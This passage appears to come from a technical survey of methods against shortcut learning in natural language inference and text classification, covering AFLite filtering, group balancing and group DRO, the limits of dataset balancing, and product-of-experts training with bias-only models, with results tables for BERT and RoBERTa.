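2. Use this encoder to turn every remaining example into a vector. The vectors stay fixed from here on.
3. Train a linear classifier on a random sample of the vectors, 50,000 for SNLI, and have it predict the labels of the others. Repeat this 64 times with different samples.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct:

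$$s_i = \frac{\text{correct predictions for example } i}{\text{all predictions for example } i}$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to 10,000 at a time for SNLI, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than 10,000 reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The score counts only predictions for examples outside the classifier's training sample, so memorisation cannot raise it. A high score means that a linear classifier can predict the label from a pattern in the vectors that other examples share. This pattern may be a shortcut or a valid clue that the encoder represents well, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

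AFLite's repeated filtering removes more easy examples than a single pass does. When Le Bras and colleagues instead removed the most predictable SNLI examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% on an AFLite version of the same size.

WinoGrande shows the kind of pattern AFLite can find. Its fill-in-the-blank questions have two possible answers, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large when the trophy does not fit into the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. One of the pairs AFLite removed was about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can answer by matching positive words with positive words, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

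Word statistics do not reveal this pattern. Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the two answers along the main axis of RoBERTa's vectors. AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while a filter based on mutual information between words and answers reduced it only to 2.42.

Filtering also left about a third of the remaining questions without their partners. For these questions, the words common to both versions were no longer guaranteed to occur once with each answer.

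### A harder test or a more robust model

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to make a benchmark harder and to produce better training data. They made SNLI harder by filtering its training and development sets. The table compares accuracy on the filtered data with accuracy after training on all the data and on a random subset.

| Accuracy (%) | All of SNLI (550,000) | Random subset (92,000) | Filtered (92,000) |
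|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Removing shortcuts explains only part of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, and that part is hard to measure. About 4 points come from having less training data. Human scores also fell by 10 points, so the filtered set contains a larger share of difficult or ambiguous examples. The choice of encoder also contributes, because a filter based on RoBERTa's vectors keeps the examples that are hard for RoBERTa. When the filter used vectors from ESIM, an older model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data.

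A lower score also doesn't show that training on the filtered data produces a better model. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a larger filtered set of 182,000 SNLI examples and tested it on datasets they had not filtered. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed HANS examples, averaged over five runs.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
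|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite (182,000) | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered set gave better results than the random subset of the same size and even the full dataset. But there are no scores for the entailed half of HANS, so the model may simply have predicted entailment less often. The constituent result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

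The benefit was much smaller on other tests. On seven further categories, including logic, vocabulary and spelling noise, the models trained on filtered and full data scored within three points of each other. On questions that need world knowledge, the random subset did best, with 56.4% against 53.9% for the filtered set. After further training on Adversarial NLI, the model first trained on filtered data scored 65.1% on the first round, compared with 58.5% for the one first trained on all of SNLI. On the later rounds the advantage was one to three points, and these figures come from single runs.

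BERT and RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande's 9,248 filtered examples did no better than chance on its filtered test set. On the same test, RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 examples from the unfiltered training set and 79.1% when trained on all 40,938. People scored 94.0%. RoBERTa must have learned something from the removed questions that still worked on the filtered test, whether valid knowledge or a shortcut too complex for a linear classifier to detect. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the removed questions as additional training data. For a new benchmark, the best policy seems to be to filter the test set strictly and keep the training set large.

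AFLite needs no labels beyond the task's own, but even its milder version discarded two thirds of SNLI. The 62.6% figure does not measure the loss in ordinary accuracy, because the development set had changed too. Training on a random subset as small as the stricter version's lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which is a rough lower limit on that version's loss.

Filtering with a model can also reduce the correlations that the $z$ test detects. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to the examples that another filter, Dataset Cartography, labels "ambiguous", meaning that a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. Far fewer words exceeded the test's threshold than in a random sample of the same size, and the reduction included common words with a slight skew.

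### Balancing labelled groups

When the shortcut is known, one can sort the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature, and balance the groups. For MNLI, the usual feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. The training set in these experiments has 206,175 examples:

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation word | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |
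| Negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |

Of the hypotheses with a negation word, 76% are contradictions ($z$ of about 110). The main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Ordinary BERT has a mean accuracy of about 83% on this dataset but about 66% on its worst group.

CivilComments, the other text dataset in this research, contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is a mention of an identity, such as a religion or gender. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. A model that relies on these mentions will wrongly flag harmless comments about particular groups.

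*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods. Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. On MNLI this leaves six groups of 1,521 examples, 9,126 in total, or about 4% of the data. Group reweighting keeps all the data but draws the training batches so that all groups are equally common on average. Each entailed example with a negation word is then drawn 44 times as often as each entailed example without one.

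Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the model to minimise the average loss of its worst group instead of the average over all examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Always training on the worst group alone is unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

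1. Draw examples from a group and compute their loss, $\ell_g$.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the model with the gradient of this loss multiplied by $q_g$.

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss and reduces that weight as the model improves on them. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

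Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training teaches a network the valid features as well as the shortcut, and that the final layer then gives the shortcut too much weight. Their clearest evidence comes from pictures of birds. In one training set, water birds always appeared on water and land birds always on land. The resulting model got only 38% right in its worst group when birds and backgrounds were mixed, but 94% when the background was plain grey. It could recognise the birds, but relied on the background when there was one. Their remedy has four steps:

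1. Fine-tune the model as usual on the whole training set and discard its final layer.
2. Take validation examples with known groups, keep all of the smallest group, and sample the same number from each of the others.
3. Train a new final layer on the encoder's vectors for these examples. This is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different samples and average the weights.

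Held-out examples worked better for the new layer than reused training examples. The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty.

### Results on MNLI and CivilComments

All scores in the next table are for BERT. The untreated models differ between studies, especially on CivilComments, so gains can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, mean | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, mean |
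|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary | 66.4 | 82.8 | – | – |
| | Group reweighting | 64.8 | 81.2 | – | – |
| | Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | – | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Ordinary | 67.6 | – | 61.3 | – |
| | Group subsampling | 68.9 | – | 71.8 | – |
| | Group reweighting | 69.6 | – | 72.0 | – |
| | Group DRO | 78.0 | – | 69.9 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
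| | Last-layer retraining | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

On CivilComments, simple balancing does as well as group DRO. On MNLI it gains little or nothing, while group DRO gains 10 to 11 points but lowers mean accuracy by 1.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words affect only a small part of MNLI. They occur in 7% of its hypotheses, but balancing gives those examples half of the training weight, so the model learns less from the rest. Group DRO shifts weight only as far as the losses require. On CivilComments, 40% of comments mention an identity, so balancing changes the data much less.

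The correlation disappears if the three labels are equally common among hypotheses with a negation word and equally common among those without, even if the groups with and without negation words differ in size. Cutting each label to 1,521 examples with a negation word and 57,498 without one would leave 177,057 examples, 86% of the data. None of the methods in the table does this. It would discard far less data than group subsampling, but the model would still see few examples with negation words, so the effect on the worst group is uncertain.

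Balancing only the labels, which requires no knowledge of the groups, had mixed results. Weighting toxic and harmless comments equally raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 67.5%. Discarding harmless comments until the two labels were equally common lowered it to 51.2%. Idrissi and colleagues advise against this kind of discarding.

### Why early stopping matters

Reweighting and group DRO both depend on early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, hardly better than the 65.7% from ordinary training. By then the training loss was close to zero in every group, so changing the groups' weights made little difference. The model had memorised the rare examples instead of learning a rule that covered them. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7%.

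Subsampling depends less on early stopping and weight penalties than reweighting or group DRO does. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison without early stopping and with only a weak penalty on large weights. Averaged over the two text datasets and two image datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

Results for linear classifiers suggest a reason. Without such restraints, logistic regression on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Reweighting doesn't move this boundary because it keeps all the examples, but subsampling can move it by removing some of the closest ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, cutting the groups to equal size lowers the worst group's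 error for linear classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common. Both arguments are consistent with the experiments, but neither proves anything about BERT.

Subsampling is also fast. A typical epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for ordinary training and group DRO, so it is a sensible first method to try when the smallest group is large enough. Idrissi and colleagues compare methods only by worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much subsampling lowers mean accuracy.

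### The cost of group labels

Group subsampling, group reweighting and group DRO need a group label for every training example. In practice they also need group labels for the validation set, which is the only place last-layer retraining needs them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the worst-group score fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for group DRO and 17 for reweighting, averaged over the four datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has a validation set with group labels should use it to train the final layer as well as to choose settings. Their method, last-layer retraining, lowers mean accuracy by 0.7 points on MNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments.

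How much work these labels take depends on the shortcut. A text search can find negation words, and a short program can measure word overlap, but it may take a human reader to tell whether a comment refers to a particular religion or gender. When software can detect the shortcut, the labelling work is therefore no reason to avoid group DRO, which has the best results on MNLI.

Balancing labelled groups addresses only the shortcut used to define them. Du and colleagues raise this objection to dataset refinement in general in their survey, because the refined data may still contain patterns that people find hard to recognise. In MNLI, the groups cover even the negation shortcut only partly, because the standard list of four negation words omits "not". Defining the groups by more features helps only to a limited extent, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups, and the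 smallest group, with 1,521 examples, can only shrink.

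## How far balancing can go

Every balancing method uses either a list of features or a classifier that replaces the list. Researchers disagree about whether any such list could be complete and whether a perfectly balanced dataset would be worth having.

### Competency problems

The statistical test of Gardner and colleagues assumes that no single word should give away the label. They call a task with this property a competency problem. For any single feature $x_i$, all $K$ labels are then equally likely:

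$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

Their reason is that a fluent speaker knows "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the word helps anyone who only wants to sort reviews, but they worry that it also lets a model pass a test of language understanding without working out what the words mean together.

They use a simple model to explain why real datasets violate the assumption. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and an annotator draws examples from an unbiased source. When an example combines a certain word with a negative label, the annotator rejects it with probability $r$ and draws another. All the positive examples with the word survive, but only a share $1-r$ of the negative ones, so

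$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, 52.6% of the examples containing the word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the skew easier to detect. Substituting the share into the formula for $z$ gives $z = \sqrt{n}\,r/(2-r)$, so the word passes a threshold of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if the same instructions bias them all in the same direction.

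The model explains why large datasets contain so many detectable skews. It doesn't show that each one does much harm, since a classifier that relied on this word alone would be right only 52.6% of the time.

### The dilemma

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the assumption from words to combinations of words. Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase as easily as that of a word, so by the same reasoning no phrase should predict the label either. They illustrate the problem with four sentences:

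| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset is balanced for single words, but each pair of words still determines the label. A model can reach perfect training accuracy by learning how "not" changes the meaning or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises them will misclassify "not very good", because it contains "very good", and can only guess the label of "good".

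To balance the pairs as well, each would have to occur with both labels. In sentences this short, that means repeating all four with the opposite label, such as "very good" with a negative label, which leaves nothing to learn. Longer sentences only postpone the problem. For example, adding a copy of each original sentence with "nobody finds it" in front and the label reversed would balance every pair across the eight sentences, but combinations of three would determine the label. Once balancing covers combinations as long as the longest text, every complete text must occur equally often with each label.

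This argument rules out balancing every combination, but few people would attempt that. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove all the shortcuts and still leave the model enough to learn from. The limit is also less severe for tasks with two texts. Pairing each hypothesis with premises that give it different labels balances every combination of words in the hypothesis, and the model can still learn from the premises.

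The other half of the dilemma depends on a broad definition of a shortcut. "Not good" predicts negative sentiment because of what the words mean, so a model that learns this has learned part of the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky would still count this correlation as spurious because it can fail in a wider context, such as sarcasm, but almost any rule can fail in this way. They also acknowledge that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation.

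They argue further that complete balance would be undesirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A dataset balanced against such assumptions could not teach them. Social stereotypes are an exception, because there the aim is to stop the model from having a default. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three alternatives:

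- Collect more examples with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when the usual associations fail.
- Let models abstain or ask for more information. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, though the sentence could be either.
- Train on few labelled examples or none, and spend the annotation budget on larger test sets.

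They did not test any of these against balancing. The first is close to adding counterexamples, which is itself a way to balance a dataset.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested how balancing single words affects word combinations. They used an optimiser to weight the training examples so that the labels were as evenly represented as possible among the examples containing each word. They did this for all words that occurred at least 100 times, then checked 200 random word pairs. Besides SNLI, MNLI and QQP, they used QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a feature's label shares and the shares expected if it were uninformative.

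| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 | 8.4 | – | – |

The method left word pairs less balanced on the datasets where it helped with single words. On MNLI, where single words were already nearly balanced, it made even those less balanced.

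The team then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the three datasets that had improved. Among test examples containing the words most strongly tied to a label, they compared accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with another label. On SNLI and QQP, the models were still more accurate on the usual labels (p ≤ 0.000012). On QNLI, there was no longer clear evidence of a difference, though the evidence had been weak before the treatment too.

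One likely reason is a lack of variety. In the SNLI training set, 2,368 examples with "nobody" in either sentence are contradictions and 13 are not. Full balance would give each of the 13 about 360 times the weight of a contradiction, but the model would still train on only 13 different examples of "nobody" without a contradiction.

These results confirm that balancing words can leave combinations of words as predictive as before, or make them more so. They are weaker evidence against balancing in general, because the weights removed only 30% of the average imbalance in SNLI, and p-values measure the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size. The examples with unusual labels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the word. Z-filtering combined with generated text balanced word pairs as well as words and brought modest gains on the hard subset of SNLI, so partial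 balancing seems to work better when it includes combinations and new examples.

### Uninformative and irrelevant features

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that treating any feature that predicts the label as a problem, as researchers in this debate have so far, confuses two properties. A feature is uninformative if knowing it does not help to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature in the text would leave the label the same.

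Suppose 100 restaurant reviews include 40 positive and 10 negative reviews of pizza, and 10 positive and 40 negative reviews of sushi. The word "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, since 80% of the reviews that contain it are positive. But changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" does not change the sentiment. Relying on the word "pizza" is therefore a true shortcut, and it would fail among reviewers who prefer sushi.

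The opposite case is also possible. Suppose that positive reviews say "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", negative reviews say "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious", and all four are equally common. As in the four-sentence dataset above, no word on its own predicts the label. But changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", reverses the label, so a good model has to use both words.

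Real reviews are unlikely to be so evenly divided. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive reviews that avoid negation ("was delicious"), and $\beta_-$ the same share for negative reviews ("was disappointing"). Negation is uninformative only if $\beta_+ = \beta_-$, and the adjectives are uninformative only if $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. Both conditions hold only when both shares are one half. If reviewers of both kinds avoid negation 90% of the time, negation is uninformative, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. Balancing the adjectives as well would require half of all positive reviews to use phrases like "wasn't disappointing".

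Eisenstein concludes that almost any realistic dataset will break the competency assumption, often for reasons unrelated to bias. A statistical test can therefore find candidate shortcuts, but deciding which ones are actual shortcuts requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that the best-known NLI shortcuts are difficult cases for balancing. Removing "not" from a contradiction usually changes the label, so a model has to take account of the word without relying on it alone. The same is true of word overlap. For comparison, they added "!!", an irrelevant feature, to some MNLI hypotheses. They then trained RoBERTa-large either only on examples with a given feature or only on examples without it, with the labels balanced in each group, and tested it on both groups. For "!!", accuracy was similar in the two groups.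 For overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, which often depend on world knowledge rather than synonyms. This test is unusually severe, because ordinary balancing keeps both groups in the training set. It shows that balanced labels do not guarantee equal accuracy across groups, but Joshi and colleagues still find that balancing generally helps.

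RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MNLI, but only 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, and reweighting MNLI does not add new examples of them.

Balancing an irrelevant feature can also fail if a second shortcut is correlated with it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) describes an image experiment in which the training data were balanced for one artificial mark but not for another. Accuracy was 76.9% on similar data and 64.7% once neither mark was correlated with the label. Balancing worked better with only one artificial feature. The team trained BERT to predict whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, after adding meaningless endings to common words in the reviews. On data where the endings were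 uninformative, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% and overall accuracy from 55.8% to 58.3%.

A feature can also be informative without the model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, and kept those correlated with a label. Another language model then edited each pattern out of sample texts without changing their correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they concluded that it used the pattern. Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Balancing groups built from the confirmed patterns raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. In sentiment analysis, the classifier used none of the patterns, and debiasing against them did not help. This kind of check is therefore worth running on the encoder before balancing anything.

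### Amplifying shortcuts to test models

If some shortcuts survive any balancing, a balanced dataset may only make them harder to notice. For this reason, Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose doing the opposite when evaluating a model. They remove the counterexamples from the training set and keep only counterexamples in the test set. They identify these examples with RoBERTa-base in three ways:

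- Confidence: the model gives the correct label a low average probability during training.
- Partial input: the same, but for a model that sees only the hypothesis, or only the first question in QQP.
- Clustering: the example's label is not the most common one among examples with similar vectors.

The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large. The random subsets are the same size as the training sets without counterexamples, which contain 79% of MNLI and 82% of QQP.

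| Training data (accuracy, %) | Ordinary test | Counterexamples by confidence | By partial input | By clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 90.4 | 59.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| MNLI, random subset | 90.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| MNLI, counterexamples removed | 88.4 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 50.5 |
| QQP, all | 92.0 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| QQP, random subset | 91.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 | 71.8 |
| QQP, counterexamples removed | 88.3 | 49.0 | 60.3 | 31.3 |

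Removing the counterexamples lowers ordinary accuracy by only two to four points, but accuracy on the clustering counterexamples falls by 21 points for MNLI and 42 for QQP. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS examples falls from 56.5% to 2.9%. The few counterexamples in an ordinary dataset evidently greatly limit shortcut learning.

Like the "hard" subsets described earlier, these test sets may contain mislabelled examples, and a model that reversed the shortcut would do well on them. Results on them should therefore be reported alongside an ordinary test score.

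Reif and Schwartz also put some of the counterexamples back. Restoring 20% of them closed about half of the gap, but even with 70% restored, accuracy was still lower than with the full training set. They infer that better data alone will not solve the problem and models need to improve too. The result also supports partial balancing, since the first counterexamples bring the largest gains.

Changing the training method did not make up for the missing examples. Giving less weight to examples that were easy for a weak model raised accuracy on the clustering counterexamples from 50.5% to 50.7% on MNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on QQP. Such methods work by shifting weight towards counterexamples, and these training sets had few left.

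## Training against a known shortcut with a bias-only model

The remedies described so far change the training data. Training with a bias-only model keeps the data and changes the loss instead. Three teams proposed the same basic method in 2019: Clark and colleagues; He, Zha and Wang, in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*; and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*.

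### Two stages

The first stage builds a bias-only model, and the second uses it to train the main model:

1. Choose features that capture the shortcut and as little else as possible.
2. Train a weak classifier on these features alone, and record the probability it gives each label for every training example.
3. Train the main model with a loss that takes these probabilities into account, keeping the bias-only model fixed.
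4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

For hypothesis cues, the bias-only model is a classifier that takes only the hypothesis as input. For the overlap shortcuts in HANS, Clark and colleagues used the linear classifier described in the section on measurement, which uses five features based on word overlap and word-vector distance.

Overlap can only separate entailment from the other two labels, so they made this classifier give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability. They also weighted its training data so that entailed and non-entailed examples had equal total weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used similar features but added whether the hypothesis is a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree, and compared BERT's token vectors instead of word vectors.

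The bias-only model makes predictions about its own training examples, so it has to be too simple to memorise them. Otherwise, a memorised example would look like one that the shortcut solves. The two models can also train at the same time, as in the version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. In that case, the bias-only model's loss must not update any parameters the two models share, because those updates would teach the main model the shortcut.

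### The product of experts

The product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the bias-only model gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The training loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and only the main model's parameters change.

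Clark and colleagues derive the multiplication from Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut features of an example and $x^{-b}$ everything else about it. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid y, x^{-b})$$

Suppose that the two parts are independent given the label: once the label is known, the rest of the example provides no further information about the shortcut features. The last factor then simplifies to $p(x^b \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(y \mid x^b)/p(y)$, which gives

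$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

When all labels are equally common, as they nearly are in MNLI, $p(y)$ is constant and drops out. The bias-only model estimates $p(y \mid x^b)$. For the product to match the true probabilities, the main model has to supply $p(y \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut. The main model still receives the whole text, because a shortcut such as word overlap usually can't be removed without making the example unusable.

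The gradient shows how this changes training. Let $z_k$ be the main model's score for label $k$ before the softmax, and let $t_k$ be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

$$-\log \hat{p}_y = -z_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_j b_j e^{z_j}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\bigl(-\log \hat{p}_y\bigr) = \hat{p}_k - t_k$$

In ordinary training the gradient is $p_k - t_k$. The only difference is that the combined probability replaces the main model's own.

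For an example whose hypothesis contains "nobody", the bias-only model might give entailment a probability of 0.05, neutral 0.05 and contradiction 0.90, while the main model gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.015, 0.015 and 0.36, which add up to 0.39, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.36/0.39, or 0.92. If contradiction is correct, the loss is 0.08, compared with 0.92 in ordinary training. If entailment is correct, the loss is 3.26 instead of 1.20.

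In the first case, the gradient on the contradiction score shrinks from −0.60 to −0.08, so the main model learns almost nothing from it. In the second, the gradient grows from 0.40 to 0.92, which pushes the contradiction score down more than twice as hard. This stronger push also lasts longer, because even if the main model gives neutral a probability of zero, it has to give entailment about 0.95 before its combined probability reaches one half.

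The effects cancel over many such examples. Suppose 100 training examples contain the word, and 90 are contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral. If the main model ignores the word and gives each label a probability of one third, it leaves the bias-only model's prediction unchanged. The average loss is then 0.39, the lowest possible from the word alone, and the average gradient is zero, so the main model can improve only by using other information.

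### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

A simpler loss multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y$$

Clark and colleagues used this example reweighting as a baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a more general form, debiased focal loss, which raises the weight to a power $\gamma$:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

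They set $\gamma$ to 2 in most experiments. The example with "nobody" shows how the three losses differ:

| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss | Weight, reweighting | Weight, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Entailment | 1.20 | 3.26 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Neither kind of weighting balances the labels exactly. Among the 100 examples above, reweighting leaves contradictions with 49% of the total weight, so "nobody" still predicts contradiction. Focal loss leaves them with 9%, so the word becomes evidence against contradiction. With a weaker cue, split 60, 20 and 20, reweighting leaves contradictions with 43% and focal loss with 27%, both much closer to the one third that exact balance requires. Strong cues are therefore the main risk with focal loss, because the main model may learn the opposite association.

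Clark and colleagues showed another weakness of reweighting by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses that rules out one label 97% of the time. The bias-only model then gives each remaining label about 50%, so nearly every example gets the same weight, about one half. Reweighting barely helped, but the product of experts did help because it uses the bias-only model's whole distribution over labels.

Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026) reweights training examples rather than using a product of experts. The weights depend on the hypothesis-only model's confidence, whether or not its prediction is right. The paper labels its comparison of debiasing strengths "simulated". It reports accuracy gains only on its own tests and a small part of SNLI, and doesn't use a standard challenge set.

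### Residual fitting and the choice of bias-only model

He et al. derived the product of experts differently. They add the two models' scores before the softmax, so that the main model learns the residual, the part of the correct answer that the bias-only model gets wrong. Adding the scores multiplies the probabilities, so the loss is the same.

Their experiments compare three bias-only models. The first is a BERT that sees only the hypothesis, the second adds up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order, and the third uses hand-made features such as shared words, negation and difference in length. They also tested a cruder remedy, deleting every example the bias-only model gets right and training on the rest. The table shows the results for BERT trained on MNLI. The HANS figures are F1 scores for the non-entailed class, on which a model that always predicts entailment scores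 0.

| Bias-only model | Its own MNLI accuracy | BERT on MNLI, residual fitting | BERT on MNLI, deletion | HANS, residual fitting: lexical overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 84.5 | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 | 84.3 | 65.5 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Word vectors | 66.1 | 82.1 | 54.9 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
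| Hand-made features | 65.4 | 81.7 | 51.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

Deleting the examples that the bias-only model classifies correctly severely degrades the main model. The bias-only model is wrong on all the remaining examples, so the main model learns to reverse the bias-only model's predictions. With the hand-made features, deletion lowered the main model's F1 on the entailed lexical-overlap class from 67.2 to 10.0, while residual fitting raised it to 77.4.

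The hand-made features describe overlap most directly, and they gave the best results on two of the three HANS rules. The hypothesis-only model's success on lexical overlap is harder to explain, since it doesn't receive the premise and so cannot measure overlap. Chance may partly explain it, because results on this subset vary most between training runs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no gain on HANS from a hypothesis-only model.

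A more accurate bias-only model tends to reduce the main model's accuracy more, because it captures valid knowledge as well as shortcuts. On SNLI, the word-vector model was 81.2% accurate alone, and using it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%. The hypothesis-only model was 61.8% accurate and lowered BERT's accuracy by only one point. The size of the drop also depends on the main model. With the hand-made features, BERT lost 2.8 points on MNLI, while ESIM lost 9.2 and a still simpler network lost 13.4. BERT seems better able to solve the examples without relying on those features.

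The hand-made features include negation and overlap, but BERT's F1 for entailment rose only from 2.4 to 4.3 on the negation stress test and fell from 19.2 to 15.0 on the overlap stress test. He et al. suggest that the phrases appended in these tests, such as "and false is not true", disturb the model in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

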